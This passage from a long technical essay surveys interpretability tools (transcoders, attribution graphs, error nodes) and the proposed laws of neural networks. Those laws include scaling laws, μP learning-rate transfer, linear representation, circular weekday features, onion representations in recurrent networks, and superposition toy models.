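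To study a single prompt, the researchers add back what the transcoder misses. If a layer's true output is y and the transcoder's version is ŷ, they define the error e = y − ŷ and use ŷ + e, which equals y. For example, if the neurons output 10 and the transcoder gives 7, an error node supplies 3. The corrected model gives exactly the same answer as the original by construction, so the match is no evidence for the features. A transcoder that always output 0 would match just as well, with an error node of 10. The features should be judged by how much of the explanation runs through them rather than through errors.

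Error nodes at least show researchers where the gaps are. Ameisen's team gave Claude a request for malware written in scrambled capitals, which it refused. Almost every node on the scrambled words was an error node, so the team could not trace why, but anyone reading the graph could see that most of the explanation was missing.

Fixed attention patterns are more misleading, because nothing in the graph marks what they leave out. The graphs treat as fixed which earlier words the model draws on at each step. When the team asked Claude in which year the Second World War ended and offered three options, it correctly chose (B), 1945. According to the graph, it said "B" because of a feature for text that follows "(b)". That explanation may be correct, but it skips the interesting step, which is how the model knew that 1945 was right. That step probably happened in the attention patterns. The researchers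 had to investigate further to find features that seem to mark the correct option. They write that in many cases this limitation makes their graphs "essentially useless".

The graphs also leave out inactive features. This matters when a feature's inactivity explains the behaviour, as when Claude answers a question because something suppressed its "can't answer" features.

### Intervening on what the tool shows

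SAEs and transcoders do better on Hacking's second test because researchers can change a feature in the original model and watch the answer change, as in the Sacramento and Austin example. This is like injecting a cell under the microscope, and it rules out the idea that the features exist only in the replacement model.

Intervening on a feature can change the model's output even if the feature isn't a natural unit of the network. Pushing hard enough on a car door will move the car, but that doesn't make the door part of the engine. Almost any direction that overlaps with something important will affect the output. Some interventions may also work through pathways the model doesn't normally use.

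In a stricter version of the test, researchers predict the size of the effect. The replacement model's predictions get worse with each further layer, and Ameisen's team found that the predicted size could be badly wrong, especially with larger dictionaries. Larger dictionaries reconstruct the activations more accurately, but this did not bring a better account of how the activations affect one another.

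### Pointing the tool at something known

Galileo's contemporaries could test a telescope on a building that they could also inspect up close. The closest equivalent for a transcoder is a test on a network whose mechanism researchers already understand. *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism*, by the interpretability company Goodfire, describes such a test. The mechanism is the one GPT-2 Small uses to complete sentences such as "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17". In 2023, Hanna, Liu and Variengien found neurons that work together to make later years more likely and earlier years less likely.

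Goodfire trained a transcoder with 589,824 features on GPT-2 Small and drew an attribution graph for the 1711 sentence. It then varied the starting year and plotted how much each of the most influential features promoted or suppressed every possible ending. If a feature compared numbers properly, the endings it promoted and suppressed would change with the starting year.

Some features looked roughly right. One of the strongest features suppressed endings below 12 and promoted larger ones, especially above 60, but it hardly took the starting year into account, so it would promote 62 even for a war that began in 1790. Others worked only in a narrow range, and one affected the answer only when the starting year was 11, which looks more like a memorised case than a comparison. One fairly influential feature, ranked 14th out of 137, favoured small numbers, the opposite of what the task requires.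 Another unexpectedly promoted even numbers after odd ones, and in ordinary text it responded just before the second half of pairs such as "pros and cons".

Goodfire's description of this as a successful replication with some intriguing differences seems a little generous, since the transcoder found relevant features but did not recover the cleaner mechanism from 2023. The test also somewhat disadvantaged the transcoder, because Goodfire chose the features from a single sentence, while the earlier team had combined many, and the plots show each feature in isolation. More prompts might have removed some of the odd features.

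A deeper problem is that the reference is itself the partial result of an interpretability study. If a tool's account disagrees with it, either could be wrong. Networks whose weights a person has set by hand are a better reference because their mechanism is known for certain. But Horky's objection still applies, since a tool that works on a small, simple network may fail on Claude, where nobody can check its answer independently.

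### Whether discoveries can vouch for the tool

Lindsey and colleagues think the best way to judge their method, as with a microscope, is by what people discover with it. They also published systematic measurements, but Ameisen's team treat these as a guide for improving the tool rather than a goal in themselves. They have good reason to, because random networks do well on one measurement, the readability score.

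The argument may be circular. If people trust the transcoder because it revealed that Claude plans rhymes, and believe that Claude plans rhymes because the transcoder showed it, then neither belief has independent support. The same reasoning would have supported belief in N-rays, a supposed form of radiation that the French physicist René Blondlot announced in 1903. Dozens of scientists reported discoveries about them. In 1904 the American physicist Robert Wood visited Blondlot's laboratory and, in the dark, secretly removed a prism that the experiment needed, but the observers went on reporting the same measurements.

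The reasoning is no longer circular when something other than the tool can confirm the discovery. The second database did this for the Nudix box. In the Dallas case, anyone can read the word "Sacramento" in the model's output without looking at a feature. The label "Texas" is less secure because the researchers chose it. Discoveries also don't show how often the tool fails. A simpler method might have led to the same discovery, and engineers care most about that comparison.

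Much of this matters less for generating hypotheses. A feature that appears in only one training run can still give a researcher a good idea, provided the researcher then tests the idea another way. These issues matter a great deal for a safety scanner, because a scan that finds no problem gives researchers nothing to test further.

Lindsey's team do not expect cross-layer transcoders, which they used, to be the best long-term way to describe a model, and think it quite likely that they will switch to significantly different methods. A switch would let them check their findings with a different kind of tool, which they have not yet been able to do. If a tool built on other assumptions also finds "rabbit" at the same line break in the same poem, it will confirm the planned rhyme as Hooke confirmed Leeuwenhoek's observations of little animals.

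## Neural networks studied as physical systems: the case for a theory of learning

Better tools for looking inside neural networks would still work only on trained ones. Developers often have questions before they train a network, such as how well it will perform if they make it ten times larger, or how big its training steps should be. Physicists use laws to answer this kind of question. Simon and colleagues think neural networks obey laws too, and that a theory will eventually explain them.

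### What would count as a law

Hooke's law relates the force on a spring to how far the spring stretches. If 2 newtons stretch it by 1 centimetre, 4 newtons will stretch it by 2 centimetres. We can predict this without testing 4 newtons, but the law fails if someone pulls so hard that the spring stays stretched.

A law of neural networks would work the same way. It is a quantitative relation among a few measurable variables, it has a stated range in which it holds, and it predicts cases that researchers did not use to find it. Several other kinds of result are easy to confuse with laws:

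- A regularity is a pattern that keeps turning up, such as larger language models making better predictions. It becomes a law only when someone can say how much better.
- A theorem follows from its assumptions by proof. Real networks may not satisfy the assumptions.
- A mechanism is a set of steps by which something happens, like the route from Dallas through Texas to Austin. It can explain one case in full without giving a number for any other.

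One finding about training involves a theorem, a law and a mechanism. Training moves a network downhill on a surface whose height is its error, and the sharpness s measures how steeply that surface curves. Suppose there is only one weight, θ, and the error is ½sθ². The training rule then gives

θ(t+1) = θ(t) − ηsθ(t) = (1 − ηs)θ(t)

where η is the learning rate, which sets the size of each step. Let η be 0.1. If s is 19, each step multiplies the weight by −0.9, so it hops from one side of the valley to the other but gets closer to the bottom. If s is 21, each step multiplies it by −1.1, and it hops further away every time. Training is stable only when s is below 2/η, which is 20 here. That is a theorem about a very simple valley.

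Real networks have far more complicated surfaces. But in 2021 Jeremy Cohen and colleagues trained several kinds of network, using the whole dataset at every step, and found that the sharpness rose to about 2/η and then stayed there. When they changed the step size η, the plateau moved to match. The theorem alone would suggest that training blows up when the sharpness reaches that level. Damian and colleagues later worked out that the hopping prevents this by pushing the network towards flatter parts of the surface. The law has a limited range, because the pattern is less clean when each step uses only part of the data.

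### The comparison with mechanics

Mechanics studies how forces move objects through space. A network with a billion weights is a point in a space with a billion dimensions, and each training step moves that point. Simon and colleagues compare gradients to forces, and a trained network, which has settled in a low place on the error surface, to a ball at rest in a valley. "Learning is about movement," co-author Daniel Kunin told Imbue, an AI company that supported the research.

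The analogy would not be worth much if it only supplied a vocabulary. The stronger reason for it is that physicists have methods for systems with too many parts to follow individually, and these methods have begun to work on neural networks. The paper gives five lines of evidence:

- Some simplified networks are solvable. If you take the nonlinear step out of every layer, you can often calculate the course of training exactly. Such a network learns the strongest patterns in the data first, and ordinary networks also tend to learn simple functions before complicated ones.
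- Some problems become easier when a quantity goes to infinity. Nobody can easily calculate the motion of 100 gas molecules, but with enough of them only averages matter. Very wide networks simplify in a similar way.
- A few overall measurements, such as the final error and the sharpness, obey simple empirical laws.
- Researchers can separate the effects of hyperparameters, the settings that developers choose before training. For example, doubling both the learning rate and the number of examples per step, and then taking half as many steps, often leaves the path of training nearly unchanged.
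- Different networks often behave alike. Image generators with different designs can produce almost identical pictures from the same random noise.

These lines of evidence vary in strength. Apart from a few special cases, the solvable networks are linear in either their input or their weights. Real networks are nonlinear in both, and there is no general method for solving such networks.

Infinite limits can also mislead. There are two main ways to let a network's width grow to infinity, and in one of them its internal features hardly change during training. Theorists studied that limit first because it is easier to solve. Anyone who relied on it alone would conclude that training creates no new features, which would leave interpretability researchers little to find. Most theorists now prefer the other limit, in which the features adapt to the data.

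Simon and colleagues have seven aims for learning mechanics. It should be fundamental, meaning its results follow from the training process itself, and it should be mathematical and predictive. It should be intuitive, but comprehensive enough to cover training, internal representations and final weights in a single picture. It should also be useful to people who build networks, and humble about where it breaks down. No current result meets all seven aims, but two of the best known come close to meeting several.

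### Neural scaling laws

Language models learn by predicting the next token. Their error, or loss, is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. A model that always gave that token a probability of 1 would have a loss of 0.

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained models with between 768 and 1.5 billion weights, not counting those that represent the vocabulary. When the models had plenty of data, the loss followed a power law:

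L(N) = (8.8 × 10¹³ / N)^0.076

where N is the number of weights. To see what doubling the size does, divide the loss at 2N by the loss at N. The large constant cancels and leaves

L(2N) / L(N) = 2^(−0.076) ≈ 0.95

Each doubling therefore cuts the loss by about 5%, whatever the starting size. The formula gives a loss of 2.50 for 500 million weights and 2.38 for 1 billion, which means the typical probability the model assigns to the right token rises from 8.2% to 9.3%. Halving the loss would take 2^(1/0.076), or roughly 9,000, times as many weights.

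The loss also fell as a power of the amount of data (with exponent 0.095) and of the computing power used in training (0.050). Most other choices mattered little. For example, a network with 6 wide layers came within 3% of the loss of one with 48 narrower layers. Three variables are nearly enough to describe the performance of a system with a billion parts, which is remarkable because it could easily have needed thousands.

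Finding the right variables took some care. The trend was harder to see when Kaplan and colleagues counted every weight. When they left out the weights for the vocabulary, models with different numbers of layers fell on a single line. Researchers who are free to choose a variable could get a neat line by luck, but probably not one that holds while N grows a millionfold.

The law has limits. Networks with one layer depart from it, and so do models trained on a tiny fraction of the data. It must also fail eventually at the top, because the formula approaches 0 as N grows, and nobody could predict every next word of a novel with certainty. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a work on the theory of deep learning, therefore adds a floor:

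L(C) = L∞ + A·C^(−α)

Here C can be model size, data or computing power, L∞ is the lowest loss that scaling can reach, A is a constant, and α is the exponent. The work recommends treating such a formula as a local model of the measurements, not a universal theorem.

The exponent also depends partly on the floor, which nobody knows. Without a floor, Kaplan's formula gives a loss of 2.83 at 100 million weights and 2.38 at 1 billion, with an exponent of 0.076. If the floor is 1.5, the part of these same losses above it falls from 1.33 to 0.88, and the exponent becomes about 0.18.

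The practical advice drawn from these scaling laws has changed once. Kaplan and colleagues concluded that a developer with ten times the computing power should make the model about five times larger and train it on about twice as much data. In 2022 Hoffmann and colleagues concluded that data should grow in proportion to model size. The computing power needed is roughly proportional to size times data, so each should grow by a factor of √10, or about 3.2. The later work still found power laws, but anyone who had followed the earlier advice would have trained models on too little text.

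Nobody can reliably calculate the exponents in advance. Simon and colleagues regard doing so as the decisive test for any theory of scaling. Many suspect that the exponents come from structure in the data. For example, word frequencies also follow a power law, in which the second most common word appears about half as often as the first.

Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov (2026) tested whether scaling laws require power laws in the data in *On the origin of neural scaling laws*. They connected 8,000 points at random with 50,000 links, generated sequences by hopping from point to point at random, and trained small networks to predict the next point. Neither the links nor the sequences contain a power law, but the loss still followed one. So power laws in the data are not required, although they may still help set the exponent for natural language.

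The same researchers compared several datasets, including ordinary text. The exponent for network size changed steadily with the dataset's entropy, a measure of how unpredictable it is, while the exponent for the amount of data stayed near 0.5. If this holds more widely, one measurable property of the data would explain part of the law. But these networks had only two layers, and exponents from separate studies are hard to compare if the studies assume different floors.

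Scaling laws are roughly where the study of spectral lines was between Balmer and Bohr, with a formula that fits the data but no derivation. The constants in Kaplan's law look less promising than Balmer's as clues to a theory, because one of them, 8.8 × 10¹³, depends on how the researchers split text into tokens.

### Why the best learning rate carries over

If the learning rate is too low, training takes too long, and if it is too high, training may diverge. Developers cannot afford to train a large model fifty times to find the best rate, so they would like to find it on a small one. With the usual settings, this does not work, because the best rate changes with the model's size. In *Tensor Programs V*, Yang and colleagues (2022) trained image classifiers with between 256 and 8,192 neurons per layer, and the best rate shifted by about a factor of ten. The best rate for the narrowest network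 gave very bad results on the widest, or made its training diverge.

They explain the problem with a network simple enough to work out by hand. It multiplies its input x by n weights u, multiplies each result by a second weight v, and adds everything up:

f(x) = (u₁v₁ + u₂v₂ + … + uₙvₙ)x

In the standard setup, training starts from random weights, with each u about 1 in size and each v about 1/√n. One step with a learning rate of 1 adds θu to each v and θv to each u, where θ is now a number that depends on the network's error on that example. Among the changes to the output is the term

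θ(u₁² + u₂² + … + uₙ²)x ≈ θnx

If θ is 0.01 and x is 1, this term changes the output by about 1 at a width of 100 and by about 100 at a width of 10,000. A learning rate that suits the narrow network is therefore far too high for the wide one.

Dividing the learning rate by n stops the output from blowing up, but the weights u then hardly move in a wide network, so the first layer learns almost nothing. Similarly, a language model's word representations barely change if the developer lowers the learning rate enough to keep the later layers stable.

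The solution is to give the layers different learning rates. Maximal update parametrization, or μP, starts each v at about 1/n in size, and uses a learning rate of 1/n for the v weights and n for the u weights. The main changes to the output are then

(θ/n)(u₁² + … + uₙ²)x + θn(v₁² + … + vₙ²)x ≈ θx + θx

The first sum is about n and the second is about 1/n, so the width cancels in both. With θ = 0.01 and x = 1, the output changes by about 0.02 whether the network has 100 neurons or 10,000. Each u also changes by about θ at any width, so both layers keep learning.

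The best learning rate carries over from narrow networks to wide ones because, under μP, networks train more and more like a single, infinitely wide network as they get wider. As width increases, the curves of final loss against learning rate converge, and their lowest points stay at almost the same learning rate. In the Imbue interview, Jamie Simon compared this to bridge-building, where engineers can learn from a small model only if they know how stress and strain change with size.

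Yang and colleagues tested the method on a version of GPT-3 with 6.7 billion weights. They chose its settings by a random search on a network with about 40 million weights, which took 7% as much computation as training the large model. The resulting model had a loss of 1.98 on text it had not seen, compared with 2.03 for a model they trained with the original settings. The comparison is imperfect because they trained the first model with more precise arithmetic and, by mistake, gave the second a different kind of attention.

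Their test on a translation model is more convincing. Under the standard setup, training diverged when they copied settings from a version a quarter as wide. Under μP, the copied settings worked, and did slightly better on average than settings they found by using the same computing power to tune the full-size model directly.

μP fits the definition of a law quite well. It relates the best learning rate to the width, and it predicted good settings for a large model that nobody had tuned. The range is also fairly clear. The networks need a width of at least about 256, and the method does not work well for settings that control overfitting. The mathematics came before the practical method, which makes μP one of the best arguments that theory can help people build networks.

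It is still partly unexplained why a learning rate tuned on a small network works on a large one. The small network must be wide enough that the best learning rate no longer changes with width, but its loss must still improve with width, or there would be no reason to train the large one. Experiments show that such widths exist, but Yang and colleagues could not explain why the best learning rate settles at a much smaller width than the loss does. According to Simon and colleagues, later studies suggest that the best learning rate depends on a few statistics of the network that also settle quickly as width grows.

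### Controlled experiments on synthetic data

*Physics of Language Models*, a series of papers by Zeyuan Allen-Zhu and his collaborators, mostly borrows controlled experiments from physics, rather than the search for equations that describe training. They write programs that generate artificial text, train language models on it from scratch, and change one thing at a time. Because they made the text, they know exactly what a model could have learned from it.

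In one experiment, a model was trained on biographies of invented people. When each person appeared in only one biography, the model could recite the text but could not answer questions about the people in it, even after practising on questions about others. When the text described each person several times in different words, the model could answer the questions. Probes suggested that the varied text had led the model to attach the facts to the person's name.

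Most of these findings are not laws like Hooke's, because no formula predicts accuracy for an untested amount of variety. But they concern facts, names and questions, which scaling laws leave out. We could measure a 5% fall in a model's loss without learning whether it can answer questions about what it has read. However, invented biographies are much tidier than the internet, so each finding still needs to be tested on ordinary text.

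The two approaches can be combined. Kunin told Imbue that he wants to train networks on sequences from a known random process, for which researchers can work out the best possible predictions. He would then try to derive which features the networks will learn and in what order. If the derivation works where the right features are known, it might also work where they are not.

### Objections to the possibility of a theory

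Researchers have tried to explain neural networks for decades without finding a general theory. Simon and colleagues reply that the most interesting networks are recent, that many more people now work on the problem, and that major sciences usually took decades to develop. Older theories also favoured simple models that could not fit the noise in their data, whereas modern networks can have more weights than training examples and still do well on new ones.

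This explains the delay, but supporters of almost any unsuccessful research programme could say something similar. The findings about μP and sharpness are a better answer, because both came within a few years and give numbers that others can check.

Proponents argue that a theory of learning can be useful before it covers a whole large language model, even if, as critics worry, theorists understand only toy systems that have little in common with one. Simon's group mentions new training algorithms motivated by theory, and methods for tracing a model's output back to its training data. The argument seems right for learning rates and loss, where researchers have tested predictions on fairly large models, but it is less persuasive for features and circuits. A network with its nonlinear steps removed cannot represent most of what a language model computes, and nobody has yet derived anything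 like the Dallas circuit from a theory of training.

Some people think such theories are too fine-grained to capture behaviour, just as particle physics is the wrong place to look for an explanation of jealousy. Simon and colleagues accept that researchers need several levels of explanation. They add a psychology of networks, which studies a model's personality and goals, to the physics and biology.

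The laws found so far are often too coarse. The loss averages over billions of tokens, so two models with the same loss could differ in whether they lie to their users. A theory that explains every scaling exponent might not explain this difference.

AI systems might also work out the theory before people do. The paper responds that theory is already useful, that an AI is unlikely to solve the whole problem alone, and that people who want to oversee AI systems will need a theory they can understand. The second claim is a forecast that could turn out to be wrong quite soon. The third does not depend on who discovers the theory. People would still have to check a theory found by an AI, and the quantitative predictions that Simon's group want would make that easier.

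### Progress, rigor and a satisfying result

When neural networks are studied as physical systems, progress means finding a new law, extending the range of an old one, or deriving one from how networks learn. Removing a hyperparameter also counts, because it leaves a simpler system to explain. Better benchmark scores are welcome but not necessary. Simon and colleagues advise young theorists not to force an engineering benefit into a scientific paper, since this usually weakens the science without changing practice.

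Theorists in this tradition get rigor mainly from predictions that experiments could refute. Proofs help, but these theorists prefer an accurate estimate of what usually happens to a guarantee about the worst case. For example, forecasting a loss of 2.38 and then measuring 2.40 is much more informative than proving that the loss will stay below 10, even if nobody can prove the forecast. Theorists should choose the formula, including any floor on the loss, before training the larger model whose loss they are predicting, because it is easy to find a curve that fits afterwards.

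The most satisfying result would be a law and an explanation for it. For scaling, a theorist would measure some properties of a body of text, calculate the exponent from them, and find that it matches the trained models. Research on sharpness has come closer to this. Researchers can say where sharpness stops rising and why, and in 2025 Cohen and colleagues published equations that closely follow the path of training in realistic networks when each step uses all the data. Researchers still lack a quantitative explanation of why sharpness rises in such networks.

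## Proposed general laws of how networks represent things

Laws about loss and learning rates do not mention features, so they leave out most of what interpretability researchers study. Researchers have also made three general claims about features, and each might be a law in the physicist's sense, a quantitative relation with a stated range that predicts new cases:

- Linear representation: networks represent concepts as directions in the space of their activations.
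- Superposition: networks store more features than they have dimensions, provided each feature is rare enough.
- Universality: different networks learn similar features.

On present evidence, linear representation is a working assumption, superposition is a law only of small artificial networks, and universality is a statistical tendency.

### Concepts as directions

A language model turns each word into a list of numbers, which we can treat as a point in a space with many dimensions. In 2013 Mikolov and colleagues found that if you start at the point for "king", subtract "man" and add "woman", you land near "queen". This suggests that a direction in that space represents the difference between male and female.

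In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) proposed that networks generally represent features as directions. If several features are active at once, the activation is the sum of their directions, each multiplied by how strongly its feature is active. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) assume this form. Elhage's team expected networks to use it because most of a network's arithmetic is multiplication and addition. A neuron whose weights match a feature's direction can pick out that feature in one step, whereas reading a more complicated arrangement would take several layers.

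Some of the best early evidence for the linear representation hypothesis came from a network that learned the board game Othello from records of games. Researchers studied it with linear probes, which can only multiply a network's activations by fixed weights and add up the results. According to *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026), probes trained to identify which squares held black pieces and which held white ones were right 62–75% of the time. When the probes were instead trained to identify whether a piece belonged to the player whose turn it was or to the opponent, accuracy rose to 99%.

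The first question was harder because a piece's color depends on both whose piece it is and whose turn it is. If 1 stands for "my piece" and "black to move", and −1 stands for "your piece" and "white to move", then a piece is black when the product of the two numbers is 1. No weighted sum of two numbers can tell you the sign of their product. So the network did represent the board linearly, but in terms of "my piece" and "your piece", which the researchers had not tried first.

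Other studies in the survey found directions for sentiment, truthfulness, political leaning and the latitude of places. But the same models represent only some relations linearly, such as the one between a country and its capital, and not others, such as the one between a company and its chief executive. Merullo and colleagues found in 2025 that linear relations tend to emerge when the two names often occur together in the training data.

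Results also depend on the test. GloVe, a set of word representations, solved 75% of one collection of analogies like the one about kings and queens, but fewer than 30% of a larger one.

### Weekdays in a circle

The days of the week are a harder case because they repeat. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (2024), Engels, Michaud and colleagues grouped similar SAE features and looked at the activations each group produced. In GPT-2 and Mistral 7B, the days lay around a circle in calendar order, and so did the months.

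A circle needs two dimensions, but so does a place on a map, and latitude and longitude are simply two separate features. Engels's team therefore called a feature irreducible if no rotation splits it into two statistically independent parts, or into parts that are never active together. The circle roughly passes this test. If day number α sits at

(cos(2πα/7), sin(2πα/7))

then knowing the first coordinate narrows the second down to at most two values, so the coordinates are not independent.

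To test whether models use the circle, the team gave Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B sums such as "Two days from Monday is". They moved the activation to another day's position on the circle and set the rest of the activation to its average. In the early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as replacing the whole activation with one from a prompt about the other day. This is strong evidence that the plane of the circle carries the starting day.

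A model can represent the months as a circle without adding months by moving around it. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) studied how Llama-3.1-8B works out which month is six months after August. The model has a circle of months, but it adds 6 and 8 in base ten to get 14, then converts 14 to February. It uses the same addition mechanism for other tasks. The model may use the circle to identify the starting month and do the addition elsewhere.

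Researchers also disagree about whether points between the days on the circle represent times between them. Engels's team found that "very late on Monday" shifted Mistral's activation slightly towards Tuesday, which suggested that the circle might represent time continuously. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, found the same shift in Llama-3.1-8B but think it means little. Exact clock times shifted the activation by at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", caused similarly small shifts.

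They then tested whether the model used the shift. In prompts such as "The train leaves on Wednesday at around", they moved the activation for "Wednesday" halfway towards a neighbouring day. This changed the predicted time by less than 0.02 hours. Moving the activation by the same distance along a different direction, which separated late times from early ones, changed the prediction by one to two hours. The model represents the time of day almost entirely outside the plane of the circle.

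Prompts that were uncertain between two days did not produce activations in the gaps either. When a prompt gave two days equal weight ("sometimes on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday"), the activation stayed close to the line from the centre to one of those days and moved 21–27% nearer to the centre. In ordinary web text, the activations for a given day were widely scattered, mostly because the surrounding text shifted all seven days together. Once Gupta's team subtracted that shift, the activations fell into seven clusters.

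Their remaining evidence is less certain. They measured how much a small change in an early layer affected a late one, and found that the model was less sensitive near the seven days than between them. Earlier research suggests that activations a network normally produces lie in such insensitive regions, but Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows how reliable this sign is. They also studied only one concept, which has just seven values, and a continuous concept such as colour might give different results.

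Seven spokes, one for each day, fit the linear picture better than a continuous ring does. In 2024 Chris Olah of Anthropic, one of Elhage's co-authors, wrote that their definition had conflated two claims, that features are one-dimensional and that they behave linearly. He thought the second mattered more. Linear behaviour requires that a network combine features by adding them and make a feature more intense by scaling it up. A circular feature can meet both conditions if the angle gives the day and the distance from the centre gives the intensity, which is roughly what happened when the prompts became less certain.

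### An onion in place of directions

Olah also wrote that if features turned out not to be linear in this sense, the field would be "back to the drawing board". A month later, *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations* (Csordás, Manning and colleagues, 2024) described a case in which scaling a feature changes its meaning.

They trained recurrent networks, which read one token at a time and update a running state, to repeat sequences of up to nine tokens. If a network followed the linear picture, it would store the token at each position in its own part of the state. The largest networks did this. When the researchers replaced the part for one position, the output at that position changed as expected every time in networks with a state of 1,024 numbers, but almost never in networks with a state of 48 or 64. Yet the small networks repeated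 at least 95% of sequences perfectly.

They did it by storing every token at a different size. Suppose there are only two tokens, a = (1, 0) and b = (0, 1), and the network multiplies the first token in the sequence by 1, the second by 0.1 and the third by 0.01. The sequence a, b, b becomes

(1, 0) + 0.1 × (0, 1) + 0.01 × (0, 1) = (1, 0.11)

To read this back, the network outputs a, which has the larger entry, and subtracts that entry, leaving (0, 0.11). It then outputs b, subtracts 0.1 and continues with what remains. Csordás and colleagues call this an onion representation because the network has to peel off one layer to reach the next.

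A linear reader cannot tell from any one direction whether the second token is a. The first entry is 0.1 if a comes only second, 1 if a comes only first, and 1.1 if a comes both first and second. The second token is a at 0.1 and 1.1 but not at 1, so no single threshold separates the cases. The second entry adds no information, because the two entries always add up to 1.11.

To test this explanation, the researchers learned a vector for each token and a scale for each position, and used them to swap one token for another in the network's state. In networks with 64 numbers in their state, the swap worked 87% of the time, but only 21% of the time when the researchers switched off the learned exponential and linear changes in scale. The swap also worked 94% of the time on the largest networks, which store each position in a separate place. A successful swap therefore doesn't by itself show that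 a network uses an onion, and the evidence for the small networks also depends on linear swaps failing.

The networks are tiny, the task is artificial, and current language models are mostly transformers, which are not recurrent. Onion representations also work only for reading a sequence in order. Csordás and colleagues suspect that large models could have a similar need to save space, since they represent an enormous number of features, but they did not test this. Their result refutes the claim that all networks represent all features linearly, but it doesn't show how often language models represent features nonlinearly.

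### How the linear claim could be wrong

In 2024, Lewis Smith distinguished two versions of the linear representation hypothesis. The strong version, that networks represent all features linearly, is false because the onion representation is a counterexample. The weak version, that networks represent some features linearly, is true but almost impossible to refute. Whenever a linear probe fails, a supporter can reply that the feature was not one of the linear ones, or that the researcher probed for the wrong feature, as happened when researchers probed an Othello network for black and white pieces.

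Lee and colleagues propose to make the claim specific enough to fail. A researcher would name the model, the layer, the feature and the data, choose an error measure and a tolerance ε, and then look for weights W and a constant b such that

average over inputs x of error(W·h(x) + b, y(x)) ≤ ε

where h(x) is the activation and y(x) the correct value of the feature. With a tolerance of 5%, "my piece" passes in the Othello network because the probe is wrong 1% of the time, and "black piece" fails. Whether the network uses the feature is a separate claim, which only an intervention can test.

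Each such claim is falsifiable, but thousands of them do not add up to a law. A law would have to predict which features will be linear, in which layers and in which models. Merullo's finding about names that occur together is a start, and if it became a formula it could predict whether an untested relation would be linear. The proofs that training favours linear representations apply only to a model's last layer, but experiments usually find the clearest examples in the middle layers.

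Researchers mainly use the linear representation hypothesis as a working assumption. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) treats it as a family of hypotheses that differ over which representations count as the same. Lee's team counted 612 papers that used its name by December 2025, up from 16 two years earlier, and many of those they classified used it to justify linear probes, SAEs or steering. Using it this way is reasonable as long as the tools work, but it can hide exceptions, since researchers with only linear tools will rarely find nonlinear structures such as onion representations.

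### Two features in one dimension

Linear representation does not determine how many directions a network can use. The number of directions that are nearly at right angles to one another grows exponentially with the number of dimensions, and Elhage's team thought that networks use this when features are rare.

They tested the idea on networks small enough to understand completely. The input x is a list of invented features, most of which are usually 0. The network squeezes the list into fewer numbers, h, and tries to rebuild it:

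h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b) = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

Each column of W is the direction that stores one feature. Wᵀ is W with its rows and columns swapped, so the network reads each feature along the direction that stores it. The constants b shift the results, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with 0.

In one experiment the network had five features of different importance and only two dimensions. When the features were always active, the network stored the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the other three. When each feature was 0 in 80% of cases, the network stored four, in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90% it stored all five as a pentagon.

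A simpler case shows why. Take two equally important features and a single number h. Each feature is active with probability p, independently of the other, and an active feature is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1. The network could share h by giving the features opposite directions, so that W = (1, −1), with b = 0. Then

x₁′ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂) and x₂′ = ReLU(x₂ − x₁)

If x₁ is 0.8 and x₂ is 0, the network outputs 0.8 and 0, which is exactly right. If x₁ is 0.8 and x₂ is 0.5, it outputs 0.3 and 0, so both are wrong by 0.5. When both features are active, each error always equals the smaller of the two values. The square of the smaller of two random numbers between 0 and 1 averages 1/6, so the two squared errors add up to 1/3 on average. Both features are active with probability p², which makes the expected loss

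p²/3

Alternatively, the network could store the first feature perfectly and always guess the mean of the second, which is p/2. The expected squared error of guessing the mean is the average of the square minus the square of the average:

p/3 − (p/2)² = p/3 − p²/4

Sharing has the lower loss when p²/3 < p/3 − p²/4, which simplifies to p < 4/7, or about 0.57. If each feature is active 10% of the time, sharing gives a loss of 0.003 and storing one feature gives 0.031. If each is active 90% of the time, sharing gives 0.27 and storing one feature gives 0.0975, so the network does better by storing only one.

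The switch resembles the melting of ice. At any temperature, the stable form of water is the one with the lower free energy. Ice and liquid water have equal free energy at 0°C, where the stable form changes abruptly, although the free energy itself does not jump. Here p corresponds to temperature and loss to free energy. At p = 4/7 the two losses are equal, but the best weights jump from (1, −1) to (1, 0), and the slope of the lowest loss drops from about 0.38 to 0.05. Physicists call such a jump a phase change, and Elhage and colleagues found that one governs whether their networks use superposition.

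The value 4/7 comes from comparing two fixed solutions. A trained network can adjust all its weights and constants and may find a better solution than either, so it could switch at a different value of p.

### Superposition outside the toy model

The calculation also assumes that the features occur independently, but features of real text do not. If two features are always both 1 or both 0, opposite directions are the worst choice, because the features cancel and the network outputs 0 for both. If they share a direction, with W = (0.71, 0.71), the network rebuilds them almost perfectly.

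Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, studied correlated features by training small models to compress records of which words occurred in passages of internet text. Related words formed clusters and cycles. Researchers had seen these shapes in real language models, but the standard account of superposition did not explain them. This result may explain why models place the weekdays in a circle, and it means the toy model's pentagons are a poor guide to how language models arrange features.

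Whether this phase change occurs depends on the type of network. *Sparsity and Superposition in Mixture of Experts* (2025) repeated the experiment with networks made of smaller ones, called experts. It found a clear phase change whenever there was one expert, but usually not when there were several. This exception matters because many large language models use several experts.

Nobody has been able to test the claim directly on a language model, because the true features of a real network are unknown. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) used a toy model with 100 features and 20 dimensions to study why tiny changes to an input can make a network give the wrong output. The researchers could measure superposition exactly because they had invented the features themselves.

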